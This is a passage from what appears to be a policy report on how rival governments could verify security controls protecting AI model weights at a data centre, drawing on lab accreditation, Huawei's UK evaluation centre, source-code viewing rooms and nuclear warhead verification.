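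The suspicion was still reasonable, because the NSA did plant a backdoor in another standard (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST standardised in about 2006, generated random numbers using two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. Anyone who knew a secret number d for which P = dQ could use a short stretch of the generator's output to predict what came next, including other people's secret keys. Whoever chose the points could easily have chosen d first.

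Critics could therefore describe exactly how a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would work, which they never could for the NIST curves. It was also so slow that nobody had a good reason to want it, and a critic whom Willison quotes could not understand why the NSA insisted on including it. Despite wide public criticism, NIST did not withdraw it until 2014, according to Surf Wiki's *Dual EC DRBG*.

B could not have told the two cases apart by the NSA's reputation, since the NSA had supplied both sets of numbers. A and B can avoid this problem by choosing such numbers together. Each side picks a random number and gives the other a sealed commitment to it. They then reveal both numbers and hash them together. If B picks its number at random and keeps it secret until A has committed, A cannot steer the result.

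### Whether technical requirements were the obstacle

| Case | Secrets to disclose | Ownership | Legal reach | Origin of cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI | Product details, to Chinese partners | Only selected Chinese companies received the algorithm | Not at issue | A Chinese algorithm that foreigners could not obtain freely |
| Compulsory certification | Source code, to Chinese laboratories | No formal condition | Not at issue | Foreign algorithms allowed if public and tested |
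| MLPS, level 3 and above | Source code and encryption keys | Chinese developers and intellectual property | Not at issue | Subject to Chinese encryption rules |
| EUCS, top tier | Not at issue | No control from outside the EU | Immunity from non-EU law | Not at issue |
| NIST curves | How the NSA chose the seeds | Not at issue | Not at issue | Numbers from a foreign intelligence agency |

In 2008 the American associations also complained about technical requirements, objecting that some Chinese standards seemed out of date and that companies might have to develop separate products for China. But a company can usually meet a technical requirement by spending enough money, whereas it cannot take back source code that a rival has read. Internet News' *New China Security Fragments Wi-Fi Future* reported that the chief executive of Netgear, a maker of Wi-Fi equipment, thought WAPI would be little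 trouble to accommodate, though Netgear had just formed an alliance with one of the approved Chinese companies. An analyst in the same article disagreed, saying that profit margins on Wi-Fi equipment were too thin to pay for the changes.

In a later dispute, the technical question is easier to separate from the others. In 2011 an international standards group approved ZUC, a Chinese encryption algorithm, as an option for 4G phone networks. American companies then reported that China would allow only domestic algorithms on its 4G networks and might demand intrusive tests. The US government objected, and in December 2012 China agreed not to make any particular encryption compulsory. A year later it promised not to ask for source code when approving equipment that used ZUC. USTR records both concessions, and neither required changing the algorithm.

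These cases only partly support the earlier prediction that governments which distrust each other will argue mostly about who does the checking. The dispute over compulsory certification and the later American ban on Chinese test laboratories fit the prediction, but the arguments over WAPI, MLPS and EUCS were mainly about who could supply the product or service. In the EU, supporters of immunity worried less about false certificates than about cloud companies that could pass every test honestly and still have to obey a foreign government.

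At Larch Hill, B would have less bargaining power than any of these governments. China could offer access to a huge market, and the American chip companies could threaten to leave it. B can offer A's company nothing comparable and would probably see less of its code than China saw of Windows. B should therefore focus on requests that reveal few secrets, such as published encryption algorithms, jointly chosen constants, and security devices that A's company buys from manufacturers in a third country.

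## Accreditation: who checks the laboratories

Someone in A or B still has to test a security device bought from a third country, and the other side may doubt that tester's skill or honesty. In most industries, laboratories address such doubts by having an accreditor examine their work. Accreditation is a fairly good check of a laboratory's competence, but a poor guide to whether it would report a result that its government wanted to hide.

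### The standards and the accreditors

International standards cover every body in the chain behind a certificate. ISO/IEC 17025, for laboratories, requires competent staff, calibrated equipment, suitable methods and records detailed enough for someone else to repeat a test. ISO/IEC 17065, for certification bodies, prohibits the people who evaluate a product from also deciding whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditors from offering the testing or certification services they accredit.

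An accreditor's assessors visit the laboratory, read its records and watch its staff at work. They also check its results in comparison exercises, in which several laboratories measure the same object. For example, laboratories in A and B might both test a device that limits outgoing data to 630,000 bits per second. If one measured 900,000, the assessors would know something was wrong and could look for the cause.

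A team that tries to break into Larch Hill is much harder to assess. Nobody knows how many ways in there are, so a team that finds none could be excellent or hopeless. Assessors can confirm that the team has the right qualifications and followed its method, but the laboratories that repeatedly missed the EUCLEAK flaw would probably have passed that check.

Accreditors also evaluate one another under an arrangement set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). A team from other accreditors assesses each member against ISO/IEC 17011, and members then treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. China's national accreditor, CNAS, has signed the arrangement, as have American accreditors such as A2LA, so on paper a laboratory in Shenzhen accredited by CNAS is as competent as one in Ohio accredited by A2LA.

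But the arrangement binds only accreditors, not regulators. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) controls the approval of phones, cameras and other radio equipment for sale. It says in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (FCC, 2026) that it has never recognised an accreditor from a country without a mutual recognition agreement with the United States. China has no such agreement, so CNAS accreditation alone does not get a laboratory into the American programme. If A's and B's accreditors both belonged to ILAC, their assessors would share standards and be used to visiting each other, but neither government would have to accept anything.

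### How American regulators came to rely on laboratories in China

A manufacturer that wants to sell a phone in the United States sends it to a laboratory, which measures its radio emissions and writes a report. A separate certification body reads the report and decides whether to approve the phone. The FCC recognises 39 certification bodies, 23 in the United States and 16 in seven countries that have agreements with it. The FCC considers an accredited laboratory competent as long as the accreditor reassesses it at least every two years.

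Laboratories once also had to be in the United States or a partner country. The Obama administration dropped this condition in 2015, according to an FCC (2026) news release that calls the result an "unfair system". Laboratories elsewhere could then take part if an FCC-recognised accreditor had approved them. The three accreditors that do this work in China are all American.

By 2025, laboratories in China tested more than 82 per cent of newly approved devices (Neenan, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, 2026), while laboratories in the United States tested about 4 per cent (Reuters, *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 2026). The United States government thus accepted test results from a rival's territory for a decade. An American accreditor vouched for the laboratory, and a certification body in the United States or a partner country issued the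 certificate, so the government did not rely on any Chinese institution to vouch for the results.

B could borrow this design by having its own accreditor examine the laboratory in A that tests Larch Hill. B would learn more from this than from ILAC membership. A would have to let B's assessors watch the laboratory at work, but they could watch it test an empty building with ordinary equipment instead of the site that holds the weights.

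Since 2025 the FCC has been dismantling its own system. It has refused laboratories because their work was poor, because of who owns them, or because their country does not treat American laboratories equally.

### Poor work: the Dongguan laboratory

In March 2026 FCC staff asked SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, why several of its reports contained the same test data for different products. The laboratory did not dispute the finding, named 21 more products with identical reports and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures". In its *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), the FCC tentatively counted 33 incorrect or falsified reports from the laboratory, which had supported about 300 applications. It also tentatively found that the laboratory had acted wilfully, which in American law can include careless disregard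 of the rules. In July the FCC opened a similar case against a laboratory in Shenzhen.

A2LA accredited SLG-CPC, so the fault does not lie with a Chinese accreditor. The FCC had recognised the laboratory in 2021, and under the two-year rule A2LA should have reassessed it at least twice before the copying came to light. The copying may have begun after the last visit, or an assessor may have read some of these reports without noticing it, because a copied table looks normal until someone compares it with the original.

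The FCC was well placed to make that comparison because certification bodies must send it the test data behind every approval. It publishes whatever is not confidential. Reports on data centres would mostly stay secret, so B could not search them for repeated results. The laboratory could instead give B a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of each set of measurements. Identical sets would produce identical hashes, which would not reveal the measurements. A laboratory that reused results could evade this check by changing a single digit, although SLG-CPC apparently didn't change any.

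### Ownership: fifteen per cent of a Swiss company's laboratory

In May 2025 the FCC voted to bar laboratories that belong to, or take direction from, "prohibited entities", which include the governments of countries the United States considers foreign adversaries. The order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), has the same title as the 2026 one. A laboratory is barred if a prohibited entity holds a stake of 10 per cent or more, and laboratories must report any stake of 5 per cent or more. By April 2026 the FCC had denied or withdrawn recognition of 23 laboratories under this rule. Some were joint ventures that carried the names of Western testing companies, including Germany's TÜV Rheinland.

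SGS-CSTC Shenzhen, which A2LA had also accredited, is the clearest test of the rule because the FCC did not accuse it of bad testing. The Swiss company SGS owned 85 per cent of the laboratory through a subsidiary, and the Chinese state-owned company CSTC owned the other 15 per cent. SGS appointed seven of the ten directors and the general manager, while CSTC appointed the chairman and the deputy general manager, according to the FCC's July *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026).

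The laboratory argued that CSTC did not control its work and had no power to do so. The FCC still withdrew recognition on 13 November because the stake exceeded the limit, as D'Attaray (2026) reported in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*. A fixed threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of influence. If CSTC had sold just over a third of its shares in the laboratory, its stake would have fallen below 10 per cent, although the FCC could still have objected to CSTC's power to choose the chairman.

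The FCC worries that Chinese law could compel laboratory staff, who handle secret products before they go on sale, to help the intelligence services. As an example, it cites a book's account of how quickly Chinese phone makers imitated Apple's iPhone X. But the phone was already on sale by then, and the FCC doesn't link the imitation to a laboratory. The general concern is more convincing than the example, because a laboratory could probably leak a design without leaving a trace.

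ISO/IEC 17025, the standard used to accredit testing laboratories, requires impartiality, and assessors can check for commercial conflicts of interest. However, the FCC notes that accreditors do not consider national security. It is hard to see how they could, because a laboratory's records would not show whether its director would refuse a secret order.

Whether the FCC objects to government ownership depends on which government it is. It accepts accreditors from 23 partner countries, and most of these accreditors are government agencies. Chi (2026) reported in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* that Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, criticised the restrictions for presuming risk from national origin and lacking evidence of specific violations. His criticism is fair in the case of SGS-CSTC, but SLG-CPC had admitted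 to reusing data.

If B applied the FCC's ownership rule to Larch Hill, it would have to reject A's certification body, which is probably part of the state, and any laboratory that A's security agencies run. B could still accept private laboratories, but A could pressure their staff. The FCC recognises this problem and now requires laboratories to disclose how many people work on American approvals and where. China's market regulator objected that the requirement broke the WTO's rule against discrimination. The FCC answered that the provisions in question do not cover the conditions for accrediting laboratories. The regulator had an interest in the dispute, since it oversees the government institute that owns CSTC.

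### Reciprocity: the vote of October 2026

On 29 October the FCC voted unanimously for a much broader rule. From 1 December 2028 the FCC will stop recognising laboratories in countries that have no agreement to treat American laboratories equally. The rule also covers certification bodies and accreditors, and prohibits anyone from doing FCC-related testing, certification or accreditation in those countries, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). Because the rule depends on location, it will exclude even an American-owned laboratory in Shenzhen with a perfect record. It will also end the arrangement under which American accreditors vouched for laboratories in China.

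The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, defended the vote mainly on security grounds. He said laboratories could let insecure equipment into the country or steal intellectual property. In April he had put more weight on fairness, saying that most testing took place in countries that "have refused to commit to reciprocal treatment". China's commerce ministry replied that it had proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement several times and that the United States had shown little interest (Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026)).

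Both accounts could be true. A government can offer to negotiate while still rejecting foreign test results, and in 2013 the US Trade Representative found that China accepted almost none. American officials may see little point in an agreement if they have already decided not to trust laboratories subject to Chinese law. In that case the real obstacle would be security, and officials would be citing reciprocity because it is easier to defend in a trade dispute.

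An agreement could take effect in stages. Some of the FCC's existing agreements have two phases. In the first, each country accepts the other's test data but still decides for itself whether to approve the product. In the second, it also accepts some of the other's approvals. A and B could start by accepting each other's measurements of the device that limits outgoing data, and leave certificates for whole sites until later, if at all.

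The FCC had little choice but to allow more than two years for the change. If China tested 82 per cent of devices in 2025, the rest of the world tested at most 18 per cent and would have to handle more than five times as many. Element, an international testing company that Chi quotes, warned of longer waits, higher costs and a shortage of specialists. B would be in a similar position if only one or two laboratories could examine A's data centres. B could threaten to stop recognising those laboratories, but the threat would have little effect if no others could take over.

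China has also retaliated. On 5 August it banned organisations and individuals in its territory from dealing with an American company, Compliance Testing LLC, saying the company had helped the FCC with its measures against China (Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026)). A laboratory that told B about a failing at Larch Hill could expect worse retaliation from A, because its staff and offices would be there.

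### Which objections better accreditation could remove

| Ground for refusal | American case | What accreditors look at now | Would better accreditation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work | SLG-CPC, for copied test data | Staff, methods, equipment and records | Yes, with surprise visits, repeat tests and comparison of reports |
| Ownership | SGS-CSTC, for a 15 per cent state stake | Impartiality, but not national security | Slightly; it could expose hidden owners but not secret orders |
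| Lack of reciprocity | All laboratories in China, from December 2028 | Nothing | No; the two governments would have to negotiate |

Better accreditation would mainly reduce honest mistakes, which worry rivals least. Country B could ask for more frequent visits to country A's laboratories, but these would not stop A's government from ordering false results.

Some regulators doubt that accreditation works well even against ordinary cheating. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its acceptance of several Chinese laboratories in January 2026, it blamed weaknesses in the worldwide accreditation system as well as conditions in China, where it said independent oversight and whistleblower protection were lacking. The FCC quotes this statement approvingly. The laboratory in Dongguan had an American accreditor, so changing the accreditor's nationality does not solve the problem.

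### When the company pays its examiner

Accreditation also leaves a commercial problem unsolved. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation* (2009), argue that companies which choose and pay their own laboratory will reward leniency. A strict laboratory finds more faults, causes more delay and may lose its next customer to a more lenient competitor, so standards can fall even if nobody lies.

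Suppose country A has ten accredited laboratories. Nine pass a weak site 10 per cent of the time, and the tenth passes one 60 per cent of the time. If an official assigned laboratories at random, a weak site would have a 15 per cent chance of passing. If the company could identify and choose the lenient laboratory, the chance would be 60 per cent. The laboratories' average quality is the same in both cases, and all of them meet the minimum standard. Accreditation could raise that minimum, but companies would still look for the most lenient laboratory that met it.

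A manufacturer seeking American approval can choose from about 600 laboratories. Laboratories in the United States can also choose from four accreditors that the FCC recognises, so the same incentive could arise between laboratories and accreditors.

#### Remedies in the American system

One remedy is to retest products after they go on sale. Certification bodies retest a sample of the products they have approved, usually 5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of retesting at least one of 33 products with false reports is 1 − 0.95³³, or a little over 80 per cent. But a product with a copied report may still meet the limits on radio emissions, and then the retest would reveal nothing. The certification body is also checking its own decisions. The testing company SGS's North American branch suggested that the FCC itself choose which products to retest, and the FCC has agreed to take a more active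 part.

Random re-examination works far less well for data centres because there are so few of them. If A had ten certified sites and auditors re-examined one at random each year, a weak site would have a 90 per cent chance of not being checked in any given year.

Another remedy is to separate the laboratory from the certification body. The FCC considered barring certification bodies from reviewing tests by a laboratory with the same owner, but did not adopt the rule. It ordered a confidential channel for reporting suspected cheating, because people in the industry may fear losing business or, where a foreign state is involved, retaliation.

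Penalties are weaker across borders. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum fine for a Chinese doorbell-camera maker that had submitted false statements, but the agency complains foreign companies have escaped such cases because it could not serve them legal papers in time. B would have the same difficulty with a laboratory in A, so it would need A's government to accept responsibility for the laboratory's work, much as the Europeans demanded of Washington in 1997.

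The FCC also asked for comments on a fee of perhaps $20,000 for each application that relies on a laboratory in a country without a reciprocal agreement. The money could pay for extra audits. A and B could also have AI companies pay into a common fund, which would hire the laboratories and assign them by lot. Companies would then have no reason to look for a lenient laboratory. This would not help if A's government wanted the site to pass, because every laboratory on the list would be subject to the same pressure.

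### Auditors for AI companies

The United States is about to face the vendor-pays problem with AI. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments from September.

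The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled which standards they should audit against. If each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, it will have a reason to prefer a lenient one. The commitments could still become useful to a foreign government if the standards covered protecting weights and an accreditor checked the auditors against ISO/IEC 17025 or a similar standard. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 would not be enough, because it covers only management practices.

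#### Examining an SL3 site

Private companies could probably examine a site at SL3, since security companies already imitate criminal gangs and disloyal employees for banks and other customers.

Accreditors could also measure how good these companies are by building a mock data centre, planting 20 weaknesses in it and counting how many each team finds. If teams from A typically found 16 and teams from B found 15, each government would have some reason to trust the other's teams. The exercise would not cover weaknesses its designers had not thought of, and the planted weaknesses would have to be new each time because teams would tell each other what they had found. But it would make it much easier to judge a team that reports no way in.

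#### Examining an SL5 site

This approach fails at SL5. The attackers at that level are years ahead of public knowledge, so the designers of a mock site would not know what to plant. Most of the people who do know work for intelligence agencies. Private companies hire some of them when they leave, but secrecy laws limit what they can use, and their knowledge goes out of date.

A could ask its own intelligence agency to examine Larch Hill, much as the United States used the NSA's experts for Common Criteria evaluations from EAL5 upward. The agency would have the skill, but it is the examiner B has least reason to believe. It might leave a weakness unreported so that it could use the same method against B's data centres.

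An accreditor could not do much to reassure B either. To assess the agency's team, it would need experts who understood the agency's methods, and nearly all of them would come from the agency itself. Evaluation by other countries' accreditors would require A to let foreigners watch its intelligence officers at work.

Examiners from B's agency would have the skill and a good reason to be strict, but they would also learn how to break in. Using examiners from a third country that both sides trust would avoid some of these problems, but few countries have intelligence services good enough for the work, and most of those are allied with one of the leading AI powers. At SL5, A and B could perhaps accredit a private laboratory to check that the listed controls are in place, but it should not certify that the site would withstand the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

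## Inspections between parties that distrust each other

If B cannot rely on A's laboratories at the upper tiers, it will want to examine Larch Hill directly, and A will want to show the examiners as little as possible. Owners of secrets have agreed to limited inspections before, covering telephone equipment, commercial software and nuclear weapons.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

The Chinese telecommunications equipment maker Huawei became a major supplier to British networks after winning work on a large upgrade for BT in 2004. It opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Analysts there looked for weaknesses in Huawei's equipment and source code.

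Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. But the staff had to be UK nationals with the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, vetted them. An early managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

In June 2013, Parliament's intelligence committee warned that this arrangement left "Huawei effectively policing themselves", according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BT's Chinese Kit* (2013), and wanted GCHQ to take over. The UK Government (2013) agreed with the committee that no complex network can be totally invulnerable and ordered a review.

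The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) kept the centre's staff as Huawei employees, mainly because employees had full access to the company's code and engineers. Non-disclosure agreements between Huawei and hundreds of its suppliers would have restricted outsiders' access. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff, and a new Oversight Board would supervise the centre. A GCHQ official chaired the board with a Huawei executive as deputy, and GCHQ had the final decision if members disagreed.

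Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and they found no major concerns. But their first audit showed that Huawei's British management had been setting the analysts' bonuses without consulting the centre's managers, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. A company could use bonuses to reward leniency, so the centre's managers began reviewing them.

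Huawei's funding does not seem to have made the centre lenient. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators. Huawei could not switch to a more lenient centre, as a manufacturer might switch laboratories, and the government had the final say over what the analysts examined. The board considered this power vital, and complained when a contractual matter limited it in practice in 2020.

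#### The board's conclusions

| Report | Overall conclusion | Had the centre matched the code it inspected to the released product? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | No |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance | For one product, which no British operator was using |
| 2019 | Only limited assurance; no material progress | Checks on a four-product pilot unfinished |
| 2020 | Only limited assurance; limited progress | For eight product builds |
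| 2021 | Progress on specific faults, but no overall improvement in quality | For eight builds, with a promise to cover all new official releases |

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) were also favourable. Its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) was less favourable, after the board had learned more about how Huawei built its software.

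The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, blamed the defects on poor engineering, such as default passwords and code that broke Huawei's own rules. It did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them, and "limited assurance" did not mean that the board suspected espionage. This was only partly reassuring, because any attacker who knew about a careless mistake could exploit it as easily as a deliberate backdoor.

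Even the limited assurance depended on the centre's detailed knowledge of the faults in equipment already in Britain. The board warned that risks from new products would be harder to manage. Repairs also needed checking. Huawei's 2019 fix for serious vulnerabilities in its broadband equipment added a command that switched off other protections.

#### Matching the code to the network

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which machines run. Source code is far easier for analysts to examine than a binary. But a supplier could show inspectors one program and install another, so the analysts' findings apply to a network only if the source code they examined produced the binary running there.

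HCSEC therefore tried to build Huawei's products from the source code and compare the results with the binaries Huawei released. The two could differ as long as the analysts could explain every difference, a standard the board called binary equivalence.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it the following year. All the new packages contained more code than before, so the analysts had been examining incomplete programs for years, including when the board issued its first favourable verdicts.

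Having all the code was still not enough, because some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). The build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with the same version number differed significantly. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, but only through a special project for Britain. The NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep this up, because matching builds was not a routine part of its software development.

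In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of one Huawei 5G base station between them, and the analysts had to examine each one. Huawei said they all came from its global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this and so could not rely on tests done in other countries.

#### What B could borrow

B could ask A's company to pay for a similar centre, where B's analysts would read the software that guards the weights at Larch Hill, without needing the weights themselves. The analysts would need to build each program, compute its hash and compare it with the hash of the program installed at the site. This check would depend on someone reporting the installed hash honestly, unless a chip could report it through remote attestation.

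The centre would have to focus on a few programs that rarely change. HCSEC had about 40 staff and aimed to examine each relevant product at least every two years. If Larch Hill updated a program every week, it would release about a hundred versions between examinations. A's company should also make its software reproducible from the start, since Huawei was still struggling to add this eight years after the first failed attempt.

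Under the British arrangement, HCSEC normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, as in 2019, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect its networks first. A would find this rule hard to accept. B has no networks to protect at Larch Hill, so A would assume that any delay gave B's spies time to break in. The rules could prohibit delays, but A could not prove that an analyst from B had kept a discovery quiet.

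Despite the inspections, the British government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by 2027. American sanctions were forcing Huawei to redesign its products, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some of them, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board had no say in the decision. Because the centre was legally part of Huawei, the sanctions also delayed its purchases of testing tools until a new company took it over that November. A and B should therefore exempt inspectors' equipment from their export controls.

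Nearly two years after the 2021 report, the government had not published another, although work continued in Banbury, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. B would need a right to see the findings even if a minister was unwilling to publish them.

### Source-code viewing centres

Microsoft and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky made governments a more modest offer, letting them read source code in a secure room. Microsoft began its programme in 2003, opened a laboratory in Beijing that year, and later added centres in other cities. Visitors could search the code and use analysis tools, but could not take copies away. Kaspersky opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018. Its visitors could also examine updates and rebuild the software to compare it with the released version.

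Neither company could count on a visit to settle a government's doubts. China's central procurement agency excluded Windows 8 from government computer purchases in 2014, more than a decade after the Beijing laboratory opened. The United States ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software in 2017, before the Zurich centre existed, and banned sales to American customers in 2024. No government appears to have announced that it lifted a restriction because of what its experts saw in a viewing centre. The centres may still have reassured undecided customers, since governments that keep buying a product rarely explain why.

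The United States mainly objected that Moscow could compel Kaspersky to misuse software with deep access to customers' computers. Antivirus software also downloads updates constantly, so a harmless program could become harmful the day after an inspection. Reading the code could not remove either concern. For the same reason, a viewing room could help B judge Larch Hill's security software but not what A's government might order the company to do.

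### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. Some American officials suspected that Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, based on distant seismic readings, which depend heavily on the rock around the explosion.

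In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union measured one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Americans favoured measuring the yield with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. This let the visitors measure the yield without seeing the bomb's design. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a protocol that allowed on-site measurements of larger tests, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December.

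This is stronger evidence for A and B than the British cases, because both sides were hostile nuclear powers and each hosted the other. They had also reduced their dispute to one number that a physical instrument could measure.

Larch Hill has a similar number, the maximum speed at which data can leave. Suppose A says the limit is 630,000 bits per second. B's team could stand outside the protected area with its own receiver while A sent a one-gigabyte test file through the device. The file contains 8 billion bits, so it should take about three and a half hours to arrive. If it arrived sooner, A's claim would be false. B would learn nothing about the weights, but it would have tested only one cable, so it would still have to search the building for others.

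### The UK–Norway information barrier

Inspectors who verify disarmament need to know that the object entering a dismantling plant is a real warhead. The owner can't let them look inside, because the design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others build weapons. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on this problem in what Hoibraten (2011) calls the first collaboration of its kind between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state. They began with a single warhead because they thought that would be easiest.

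The two countries swapped roles, with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, playing a nuclear state called Torland and Britain playing Luvania, a non-nuclear state that sent the inspectors. In December 2008 the teams negotiated what the inspectors could do and toured the site, according to the UK Government's *UK arms control verification programme*. In June 2009 the inspectors monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon and tried out two prototypes of an information barrier that the countries had designed together. The UK Government (2010) reported that this was the technology's first field test. Britain hosted another visit in 2010.

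An information barrier lets inspectors ask a yes-or-no question about an object without seeing the data behind the answer. The object could be a plutonium warhead, for example.

1. The host brings the object in a closed container, and both sides agree on a test, such as whether the plutonium has the composition typical of weapons.
2. A detector next to the container records the energies of the gamma rays coming from it. These measurements could reveal secrets about the design, so the inspectors must not see them.
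3. The detector sends the measurements straight to a small computer in a sealed and shielded box, which has no other way to send data out.
4. The computer compares the measurements with the agreed test.
5. A green light means yes and a red light means no. The device then discards the measurements.

#### How both sides come to trust the device

The host fears that the box will leak the measurements, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show a green light every time. If either side built the box alone, the other would have good reason to reject it. It helps if they design it together, especially with simple parts that both can understand. They can also test it on radioactive samples that both know should produce a green or a red light.

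Someone may still have altered the particular box in use. The inspectors can't take it home to check, because it may still hold some of the secret measurements. A common solution is to make several identical boxes and choose among them at random.

Suppose there are ten boxes. The inspectors pick one for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors will find at least one, provided they can recognise tampering. The host's best chance is to rig exactly one and hope the inspectors pick it, which happens one time in ten. If the host had to cheat in three inspections, each with a new set of boxes, its chance of escaping every time would be one in a thousand.

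A and B could choose Larch Hill's data-limiting device this way. A would worry that B had hidden a transmitter in it, so each side should take apart some of the spares.

#### Barriers around records

An information barrier could also check the site's records. For example, SL3 limits the number of people who can copy the weights to 20. A barrier could read the list of accounts with that access and show green if it had 20 names or fewer, without revealing the names.

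However, A writes the list, so it could easily give the barrier a shortened copy. The barrier would process that copy correctly and show green. By contrast, a host would find it hard to fake the radiation from plutonium without using plutonium. Information barriers therefore suit physical measurements, such as the flow of data through a cable, much better than records.

Even with warheads, a green light proves only that the object passed the test. The host could put the right plutonium in a dummy and keep the real weapon. So inspectors also need seals, cameras and continuous surveillance to show that the object came from a real missile and that nobody swapped it on the way.

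### How far the nuclear evidence goes

Most of the work on inspecting warheads has been done between allies. The US Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers 15 years of joint research with Britain, one of America's closest allies. Norway, which has also worked on warhead inspection, is an ally of both. Participants in an exercise can play rivals, but if the inspectors learn too much, their governments don't risk giving an enemy a military advantage.

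Even so, the participants' trust in the process "could be easily disrupted" in an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Those participants were allies working on a practice task, so A and B should expect their trust to be disrupted more easily. They would need to agree in advance what happens when an instrument fails or a guard refuses entry, because either side could mistake an accident for cheating.

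The United States and Russia worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on warhead inspections from 1996 to 2002, but the project ended before any took place. The *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* from IPNDV, a later multinational group, concluded that tough challenges remained, but that information barriers and inspection procedures should let several countries monitor dismantlement together. This conclusion came from an exercise, and no disarmament treaty has yet relied on an information barrier.

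### Why inspectors can't count copies

Inspectors can confirm that safeguards on model weights are in place, but not that no copy exists elsewhere. Warheads are easier to account for because each is a heavy, radioactive object that can only be in one place. Inspectors can tag ten warheads, seal the store and return later to check whether all ten remain. A thief who copies weights leaves the original behind, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

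Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has already copied the weights. If an inspection of the building would give the same result whether or not they had been copied, a clean result should leave B's estimate at 10 per cent. If the inspectors also examined logs that would expose 30 per cent of thefts, a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 7 per cent.

B would do better to inspect Larch Hill while it was still empty. Its inspectors could install seals and cameras with A's agreement and keep them working from the first day of training. B would then only have to establish that nobody had got past the safeguards since that day. A would also risk less, because there would be no model in the building during the inspection. But the method wouldn't work for models that already exist, and the inspectors would still learn the building's layout.

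Chips are more like warheads than weights are, because they are physical objects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the AI chips and set up cameras to check that declared chips stay there. They think governments could begin such inspections immediately, whereas many of the technical alternatives need years of research. Since thieves need chips to run a copied model, a reliable count would show B where in A many copies could run, but it would reveal little about a thief in a third country.

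Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, with strong precedents. At Larch Hill these might be the only way to discover a copy that left no trace in the logs. An engineer who told B's inspectors about such a copy could face prison in A, so the agreement would have to protect such disclosures, and A's courts would have to honour that protection.

All this would take time to prepare. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that any American government project to build human-level AI include a team working on verification technology, partly with other countries. Britain and Norway were still presenting new research on warheads in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), six years after their first field test. If A and B wait for a treaty before designing their first instrument together, the models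 they want to protect may be obsolete by the time it is ready.

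## Technical trials: evidence a rival can check for itself

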